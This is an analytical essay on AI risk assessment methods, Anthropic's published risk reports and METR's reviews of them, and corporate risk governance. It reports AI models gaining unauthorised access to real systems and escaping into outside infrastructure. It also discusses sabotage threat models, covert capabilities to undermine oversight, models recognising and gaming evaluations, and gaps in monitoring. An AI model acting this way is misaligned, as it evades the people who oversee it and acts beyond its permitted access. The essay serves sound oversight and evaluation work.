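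Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction for the AI group was 27%. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but an assessor would be unwise to rely on subject experts alone. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much help today's models give.

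Experts disagree even more about larger questions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' estimates with those of 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. The models' answers clustered around 10%. The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because models that learned from much the same text can share its mistakes. Averaging the researchers' answers would also be misleading, because it would hide how little they agree.

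### Recent estimates of AI misuse

Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. The team first estimated these numbers for attackers without AI, using crime data and case studies, then how they would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular hacking tasks. Human experts did this for one scenario. For the rest, the team used an AI model playing five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers.

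The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The team had selected scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so this doesn't show that it helps most kinds of attacker. The two decreases may partly result from a fault in the method, since the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the starting data justified. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The team assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the estimates are of the danger before safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

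Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic. The model has six terms: how many people have each level of training, how many of them could make a virus, how many could carry out an attack without being stopped, how many would try, how often the virus would spread, and how many people would die. Righetti then supposed that AI let an extra 10% of science graduates make a flu-like virus and helped them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

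Eleven reviewers made their own estimates, and their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters and found a similar pattern for human-caused epidemics in general. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because all these figures rest largely on judgement. Righetti's own range for the 1.0% estimate ran from 0.15% to 13%. A limit of 1% falls inside that range, so an assessor could not tell from the estimate whether the risk was acceptable.

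Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. They started from an outside estimate of $500 billion in global damage without AI, but chose most of the other inputs themselves. About 73% of the increase came from routine crime such as phishing, and they did not count any benefit from defenders using AI. If AI defences cancelled three-quarters of that routine crime, the increase would fall to $30.7 billion.

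Anterola and colleagues compared these totals with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from a California law. The comparison is loose because the law's figure is for a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total from many small crimes. To get below the benchmark, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow. They are confident only that the total for public release exceeds the benchmark, and that conclusion rests on their guesses about how much AI increases crime. If access is limited to vetted customers, whether the total exceeds the benchmark depends on safeguard figures that nobody has properly measured.

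These models are still useful because an assessor can dispute a specific part of them. Someone who thinks Righetti has overestimated the number of people who would try can change that number and recalculate the risk, which they couldn't do if the report gave only a verdict of "significant risk". But a developer should not approve a release just because the central estimate falls slightly under the limit. The risk should be under the limit across most of the plausible range of estimates.

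### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers mostly avoid these calculations by using capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Developers use evaluation results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

This makes sense because a company can test a capability before anyone is hurt, and without having to guess how many terrorists there are. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that studies of how much AI helps people with weapons-related tasks are popular because there are no reliable risk estimates for rare catastrophes.

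But capability thresholds rely on evaluation results, which don't measure risk, so they can't show whether the safeguards they require are sufficient. Test scores can also overstate how much a model helps people. METR (2026) notes that before the trial with novices, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties. In the trial, novices with AI did no better than those without it.

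A framework based on thresholds can also miss a danger if it has no threshold for it. Anterola and colleagues compared how two models released in April 2026 performed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI added safeguards because its framework had a cyber threshold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so the result did not trigger any action under that policy. An earlier version of the framework had postponed setting one, and the next version left the subject out.

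The measurements are rough. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and models do better when testers give them more computing power. Anterola and colleagues therefore want testers to fix the number of attempts and the amount of computing power in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends a safety margin between test results and thresholds because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks differed in their thresholds, testing frequency and safety margins.

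### From a tolerable risk to measurable indicators

Campos and colleagues at the research group SaferAI propose a way to connect capability tests with actual risk. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, which is the highest level of risk it will allow. This should ideally combine a probability with an amount of harm. If the harm is hard to measure, the developer can describe it in words and limit its probability, as in "no more than a 10% chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure".

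The developer then uses a risk model to turn this limit into pairs of indicators. A key risk indicator measures danger, for example by a score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how strong the safeguards are, for example by how often testers get past the filters. Each pair sets how strong the safeguards must be if the danger reaches a given level.

Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model scores 60%, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance that it causes more than $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

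Once the developer has set the limit and measured the danger, it can calculate how strong the safeguards must be. In the invented hospital example, the limit was 1 in 100 a year and the model gave decisive help in 10% of attempts, so the safeguards could fail up to 25% of the time. If a new model gives decisive help in 50% of attempts, the safeguards can fail only 5% of the time. A developer that can't meet the new requirement has to stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues recommend working this out before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to weaken the rule.

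They also apply the limit to the company as a whole, which prevents each product team from treating the full allowance as its own. A developer that uses most of its allowance on a model that is very good at coding has less left for one that is very good at biology.

The framework is better than a capability threshold alone because it requires the developer to explain why a given safeguard is enough. Its weakness is that test scores are still hard to translate into probabilities of harm, as Campos and colleagues admit, and the 2025 and 2026 models relied on a lot of guesswork to do so. Indicators also become less useful as AI models improve. By mid-2026, AI models were scoring about 93% on Cybench, so it can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. Because a high score brings burdensome duties, a developer also has a reason to test less thoroughly, which is why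 Campos and colleagues want outsiders to check the tests.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author starts with a main claim, such as "if we release this model to paying customers, the chance of a successful attack on a hospital will stay below 1 in 100 a year". The author then divides this into smaller claims, for instance that filters stop most requests for help with an attack, that nobody can steal the model and run it without filters, and that staff will notice a new way around the filters within a day. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results or a risk model. A reviewer then looks for false claims and for dangers missing from the argument.

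The advantage of a safety case is that the firm has to show its system is safe, rather than others having to show it is dangerous. This matters more as models improve. A developer can defend a weak model by showing that it can't do much harm, but for a capable one it needs evidence that the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues note that some rules, including the EU's, already require companies to justify deploying a model, and that safety cases are one proposed way to do so.

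The more claims a safety case depends on, the harder it is to be confident in it. If it depends on ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. To be 95% sure of the whole, the author would need to be about 99.5% sure of each. In practice the claims are rarely independent, since one mistaken belief about attackers can undermine several at once. A company that wants to release a product is also likely to look harder for supporting evidence than for objections, so a safety case is worth little without a critical reader who has the power to reject it.

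### Who may accept a risk for other people?

An assessor can't use any of these methods to decide how much risk is tolerable. In nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation, governments usually decide, and companies must show that they comply, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. American nuclear operators, for example, must keep the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million per reactor each year. In American aviation, the limit is one in a billion flight hours for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely.

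British nuclear regulation relies less on fixed numbers. An operator must reduce risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth, a principle known as ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". In the hospital example, a developer with a risk of 1 in 500 has met its limit of 1 in 100 and could stop there, but under ALARP it would still have to add a cheap filter that halved the risk.

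AI developers have mostly set their own limits on acceptable risk, often without stating them. They understand their models best, which is a good reason to let them estimate the risk. But they shouldn't choose the limit, because they earn money from the release while the hospital's patients bear much of the risk without having been asked. Individual consent is impractical, because a patient can't opt out of other people's use of a model. The nearest substitute is a public authority that answers to voters, although a slow or ill-informed one could block useful products and a national one can't represent patients abroad.

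Campos and colleagues agree that regulators should set the limit through a democratic process. Where no regulator has done so, they want developers to publish a limit, consult the public and justify any departure from what other industries allow. The company still chooses the limit, but outsiders can at least criticise it once it is published.

### When the average hides the harm

Even a limit that everyone accepts can allow an injustice if it applies only to the overall rate. In another invented example, a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 of 5,000 qualified men (2%) and 300 of 5,000 qualified women (6%). Its overall rate is 4%, so it passes a limit of 5%.

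The average looks better when the harmed group is smaller. If women were 10% of the qualified applicants, the average would be 2.4%, even though each woman's chance of wrongful rejection would be the same. An assessor should therefore set limits for the total, for each group, and for the gap between groups. Finding these errors also takes some work, because rejected applicants never get the chance to show that they could do the job. Recruiters could review a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's output.

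Rights also limit which risks are acceptable. A woman who loses a job because of her sex has a legitimate complaint even if the tool saves the employer more than the women lose, because the savings go to the employer. For this kind of harm, the assessor should ask whether the treatment is justified at all and whether people can challenge it before comparing total gains and losses. The assessor should also consider consent. An applicant who knows that software will rank her and can ask for a human decision is in a better position than one who never finds out, even if both face the same error rate.

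### Absolute risk and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk of a harm, whatever its source. Marginal risk is the part that a firm's decision adds. An assessor can reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two they use. If criminals can already download a free model that is just as good at hacking, releasing another may add almost nothing to a total risk that is far too high.

The best argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that this measures what the firm can change. If attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model will prevent few attacks, and hospitals will be unable to use the model to find their own weaknesses. Its customers may also move to a less careful rival. An absolute limit on risk could even stop a safer product from replacing a more dangerous one.

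The best argument against judging a release only by the risk it adds is that small additions accumulate. Suppose every developer promises that no release will add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster. After ten releases that each add nearly that much, the yearly chance has risen by almost 1 in 100, even though every developer has kept its promise. If each developer also counts its rivals' latest models as background risk, the standard gets looser with every release. Anterola and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which companies feel pressure to match the weakest rules in the industry. They also point out that OpenAI uses marginal risk to take rivals' behaviour into account, while Google DeepMind says its safeguards will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

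Absolute risk shows whether the public is safe enough, but no single firm controls it or can reasonably be held responsible for all of it. Because a regulator can be held responsible for the total, there is another reason for a public authority to set the overall limit.

Part of the solution is to measure marginal risk from a fixed baseline. In its 2025 threshold for biological weapons, OpenAI compared the help a model gives beginners with the tools available in 2021. In its cyber threshold, Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as the baseline. With a fixed baseline, a rival's release cannot make a firm's model look safer. An assessor should report this risk and give the extra risk compared with rivals' current models as a separate figure. The comparison with rivals can help a firm decide whether withholding a model would do any good, but it does not make the total risk acceptable.

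## What does a published assessment contain, and does its reasoning hold up?

AI companies commonly publish test results, but few publish a full argument about how large their risks are. Anthropic has published such arguments since October 2025, so its reports are the best material for judging whether the reasoning holds up. METR has reviewed at least part of each of the main reports.

| Report | Risk | Anthropic's rating | METR's conclusion |
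|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not negligible | Agreed, with reservations about two of the three main claims |
| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low | Agreed, but not because of the evidence in the report |
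| Risk report, August 2026 | Misalignment | Low | Agreed, as a best guess |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Automated research and development | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR accepted Anthropic's rating all five times, but it often disagreed with the reasons.

### What the reports cover

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for writing the kind of case that Anthropic's own policy would require for more capable models. They wanted to find the difficulties early. They assessed the risk of "sabotage", in which a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps with safety research might deliberately do poor work, or hide a flaw in code for a later model to exploit.

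They called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because it describes the existing risk and doesn't argue that the risk is within a limit set in advance. It therefore leaves out the last step of a risk assessment, comparing the risk with a limit, so a rating of "very low" doesn't by itself show that the risk is acceptable.

Two more documents followed in February 2026, both from Anthropic. The *Sabotage Risk Report* covered one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The *Risk Report* (2026) covered other kinds of risk as well as sabotage, and was the first in a series that the company plans to publish every three to six months.

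Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the second in the series, is 186 pages long and describes the company's risks as they stood on 15 July. It covers three threat models, or accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. In the first, an AI model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with those systems or the organisation's decisions, making serious harm more likely later. In the second, AI takes over so much research and development that power shifts abruptly within or between countries, or people lose control. The third is the production of chemical and biological weapons.

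This list is narrow. It excludes the hiring tool that marks down women, and even its choice of severe risks is debatable. In the long commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that the main threat models leave out cyberattacks.

Within these limits Anthropic disclosed a lot. The report covers "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which was then the company's strongest released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) drew attention to the company's decision to keep it in-house. Anthropic also admitted mistakes. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour in one production run, and in another case agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, changed position because Anthropic revealed such things without being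 obliged to.

### From claims to a rating

The pilot relied on three general claims about Opus 4 and a separate analysis of nine pathways to sabotage. Anthropic argued that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. If these claims are true, the model can't carry out a complicated plan, staff would probably see it forming one, and it probably wouldn't form one in the first place.

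By August 2026 the argument had become more formal. Anthropic counts a model's internal processing as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company trains its models to follow. Honest mistakes don't count. For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is:

chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

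Anthropic makes separate claims about three kinds.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

It then adds the risk from pathways it did not list and the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, and judges both low.

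Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition, so it can't make the conclusion more certain than the estimates that go into it. Most of those estimates are given in words, so a reader can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

The terms also depend on each other, as in the invented hospital example. If a model has been misaligned in many situations and nobody has noticed, the company's monitoring has probably failed, and safeguards that rely on the same monitoring would probably fail too. Mowshowitz rejects the "somewhat likely" in the table for this reason.

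Much of the argument depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". These are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that staff use to check a model's behaviour. If a model lacks them, a clean record is good evidence that it behaves well, because bad behaviour would have left traces. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims fail if this one is wrong.

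The same reasoning supports the claim that safeguards would stop most catastrophes. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, that many of the attempts would happen where the company monitors, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of being caught, the company would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if the monitor misses an attempt because it can't recognise that kind of behaviour, further attempts may not raise the chance of detection.

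The list of pathways has a similar weakness. Anthropic names eight and explains why each is unlikely or manageable, but it wrote its defences with those eight in mind, so Mowshowitz doubts that they are a fair sample of what could go wrong. Anthropic's threat model concentrates on deliberate harm, whereas the damage when OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems was mostly incidental to another goal.

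### Why the misalignment rating rose

On 30 July, two weeks after the coverage date, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured its test environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Ten days later Anthropic published the risk report and raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

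The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The company thought its case for "very low" probably still held, but it was less sure of that case than before, so it chose the higher rating.

Raising the rating was sensible, but it is worrying that the arguments led to the same conclusion as before. Anthropic has a partial defence. In the incidents it disclosed, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, so its behaviour is weak evidence that it would knowingly attack a real target. The incidents are much stronger evidence of gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, because the company found them only when it went back and searched.

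The scale is also coarse. In April Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk had risen without any change in the label. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card, the document of test results that a company publishes with a new model, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" where the body had "very low". A board deciding whether to release a model can't make much use of this scale unless somebody defines each label and states which one is too high.

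### Would the company notice a problem?

Anthropic's later search shows that a clean record can be incomplete. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found the three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff came across another set of transcripts that the search had missed. In these they found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January.

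The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding no further cases as serious. This is reassuring, though it relied on one Claude model to judge the behaviour of others.

The fourth incident also affects an earlier review. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Nobody knew about the January break-in then. The break-in happened in a test of an earlier version, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but a lack of known incidents is good evidence only if people have looked for them.

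Something similar happened with biological weapons. *The Next Web* reports that 133 million conversations with contractors ran without the filters meant to block dangerous biological requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in these filters for eleven months and then retroactively worsened its February rating. That rating had therefore been too favourable when Anthropic published it, and a careful reader could not have known, because the February report described safeguards that the company wrongly believed were working everywhere.

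Outside reviewers can sometimes see such weaknesses before the public does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on the internal version of the August report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples led the three METR reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

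### Tests that a model can recognise

Much of the evidence about a model's behaviour comes from alignment assessments, in which staff put it in difficult situations and watch what it does. The results are less useful if the model can tell it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. METR's main disagreement with the Opus 4.6 report was about this. Its reviewers thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. They knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

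Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model could recognise the test, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about 0.5%. If a dangerous model recognises the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 4.6%, so the assessor has learned almost nothing.

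Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of the August report but argues that it only partly undermines the tests. Mowshowitz replies that the problem is worst in the case that matters, because a dangerous model has the most reason to behave well when it recognises a test.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a partial solution, since a plan to cheat may appear there. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that Opus 4 would struggle to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But the reviewers thought that simple misaligned reasoning could be "instinctual", so the model might act on it without writing it down. They considered this unlikely to create a significant risk in Opus 4, largely because of its limited abilities. Bowman and colleagues report that the pilot led Anthropic to change its training to make models' written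 reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

### Conclusions that depend on weak models

In METR's review of 20 October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low in July, as Anthropic had concluded. Their main reason was again that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

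This is a serious criticism even though the two sides agreed on the rating. A company whose safety argument relies on its model's weakness has to replace that argument as the model improves, and evidence of weakness is already getting harder to obtain. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

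The dispute over automated research shows the same problem in more detail. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field, based partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. It found that the survey had too few respondents and answer options and was poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated all of it, which Anthropic's argument did not take into account.

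METR would probably have rejected the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because its own tests since the model's release had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do this work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that it could. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took into account the corrections Anthropic planned, but still found the support inadequate. Anthropic had therefore published a correct conclusion without good enough reasons for it. That is a poor basis for the next decision, because the same faulty survey could produce the same reassuring result for a dangerous model.

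The August report rated this risk "low". Anthropic acknowledged that progress was speeding up, but judged that it had not reached double the pace before AI assistance, which is the test in a threshold the company had recently reworded. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because a company should cross an early-warning threshold before the danger becomes large, but if the models had crossed it, Anthropic missed the warning.

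METR investigated much more deeply than in its earlier reviews. It saw data on training, computing power and internal models' test scores, and interviewed staff. Its main result, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for more than half of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The range is too wide to settle whether it had, since a doubling lies near the middle.

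### Old evidence and hidden evidence

AI companies change their models quickly, so a risk report can be out of date by the time outside reviews of it appear. METR published its review of the February report's research section on 8 May, a month after Anthropic assessed the more capable Mythos Preview. METR's two reviews of the August report came more than three months after the report's coverage date. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, and METR had already published tests of Opus 5.5.

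Some delay is useful because it lets reviewers see how a model behaves in public use, as METR did with Opus 4.6. But a review that arrives after the release can't help anyone decide whether to release the model. A company could reduce the problem by stating which changes would invalidate its conclusion, such as a large rise in a test score or wider access to internal systems, and reassessing when one occurs. METR's first review included a related request, asking Anthropic to specify which evidence would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

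Some text is also missing from the public version because Anthropic withholds material that could help people misuse its models or would reveal commercial secrets. In the pilot, Anthropic marked each redaction. METR, which had read the full text, considered the redactions small and justified. At METR's request, Anthropic added a general description of some of the missing evidence.

The cuts were much larger a year later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the reviewers could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a reasonable aim, and publishing the details might itself have made AI development more dangerous. But readers can't check the reasoning, so they have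 to trust METR's judgement.

The company's control over the reviews makes this harder. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes that left the conclusions intact. Readers of such reviews depend on the company's restraint, because they might never learn of a review it had vetoed.

Reviews with access to confidential evidence still improved the reports. An earlier version of METR's review of the pilot listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised the report and answered questions, the published review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. METR's questions included how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic also substantially revised its threat models after the exercise.

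### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

When Anthropic released its pilot, Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, as well as test results in the documents that accompany new models. These documents can be detailed, but each focuses on a single model. A reader can see how a model scored on a hacking test without learning how the company combined that score with its safeguards, its internal use of AI and its security to judge the total risk.

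METR's published work reflects the difference. All five of its reviews of companies' risk reports concern Anthropic. For OpenAI, it has tested models before release, reviewed the methods behind a freely available model, and helped look for weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assessed the risk from internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

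Anthropic has published more faults, but that doesn't show it is the riskier company. Reviewers found the miscounted survey answer and the weak arguments because Anthropic had published them, and nobody can examine the equivalent reasoning at a company that keeps it private. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the whole industry still lacks structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Companies report alignment scores, for instance, but it is hard to tell whether a high score means that a model is safe or that training has taught it to do well on the test.

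## What can a firm delegate to specialist staff and ethics boards?

A chief executive can't personally test a model's filters, read thousands of transcripts or work out whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, so specialists do most of an assessment. A firm can delegate fact-finding, testing, drafting and even the job of arguing against a release, but its leaders must themselves accept the remaining risk and answer for it afterwards. Much of the evidence on ethics staff and boards concerns people who had responsibility but no power to change a product.

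### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which separates the people who manage a risk from those who advise on it and those who check both groups. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) describes how an AI company could apply the model.

Product and research teams are responsible for the risk. They build the model, so they can change it, and they are often the first to see a problem. Responsibility extends from the manager of a single product or research project up to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility between several executives because this can dilute it.

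A risk team advises the product teams and challenges their work. It might explain what a new law requires, how to test for a dangerous capability, or what counts as a fair error rate. Lawyers usually belong to this group, but Schuett counts them among the people who own the risk if they have the power to decide whether a product complies with the law.

Internal audit checks both groups and reports to the board of directors. People also use the term for any check that a company's own employees carry out, but *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) uses it in the narrower sense from corporate governance, a permanent team, independent of senior management, that examines whether the company's risk management works. Its auditors might interview researchers, sit in on development meetings, or hire a team of hackers to look for dangers that everyone else has missed.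 Directors from outside the company particularly need this help because they work part-time and get most of their information about the company from the executives they oversee.

Suppose a company sells the hacking model from the earlier examples. The product team reports that its filters stop 95% of harmful requests. The risk team finds that the people who built the filters also wrote the requests used to test them. Internal audit then picks 50 alerts from the past month and finds that nobody opened 12 of them. The product team could have found the unopened alerts itself, but it had little reason to look.

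The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, publishes the standard version of the Three Lines Model, which it replaced with a new version in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the new version keeps the same structure and says that internal auditors may advise but must not take on management responsibility or make decisions. An auditor who approved a release would later have to audit their own judgement. The IIA's *Statements of Position* also call for safeguards when a chief auditor takes on some of the risk team's duties, as is likely in companies too small to staff both jobs.

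### The EU Code's four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 of the EU Code of Practice divides the work similarly. Developers that sign the Code must define four responsibilities and assign them to particular people or bodies. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, the Code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume sufficient, with easier terms for smaller companies.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in a large company | Their job in the hacking example | Smaller companies |
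|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent council | Check that the company has a sound process for judging the risk | One board member may do it |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | Fix the filters and respond to attacks | No special terms |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Estimate the risk and challenge the product team's evidence | At least one executive must have this task |
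| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Tell the board whether the tests and estimates are reliable | The board periodically reviews the process itself |

The terms for smaller companies don't repeat the rule that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or products, so a founder could do both.

The Code and Schuett also differ on who should carry out the risk assessment. Schuett gives the job to the product and research teams, with help from the risk team, while the Code includes "conducting risk assessments" under support and monitoring. The Code's arrangement seems better for a release decision, because a product manager with a launch date has a reason to underestimate the danger. But it only works if the risk team can gather its own evidence, and critics of the three lines model point out that risk teams may see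 only what product teams choose to show them.

Job titles won't solve that problem, so Measure 8.2 requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team that has to borrow computers from the product team can't run a long test without that team's permission. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy "risk culture". The Code's examples of evidence include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a rule against retaliating when an employee gives the authorities information about systemic risks.

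Companies still needed help interpreting these rules more than a year after the Code appeared. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a detailed checklist. Outside graders have started to look for the same structure. The criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* include an executive risk officer, a central risk team, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions about risk.

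### Does the structure reduce risk?

Nobody has shown that the model reduces risks to an acceptable level, and Schuett could not find a high-quality study of the question. The model is nevertheless popular. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, largely because regulators recommended it. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, although the survey left out anyone who had not heard of it. In 2021, 88% of 415 chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said the same.

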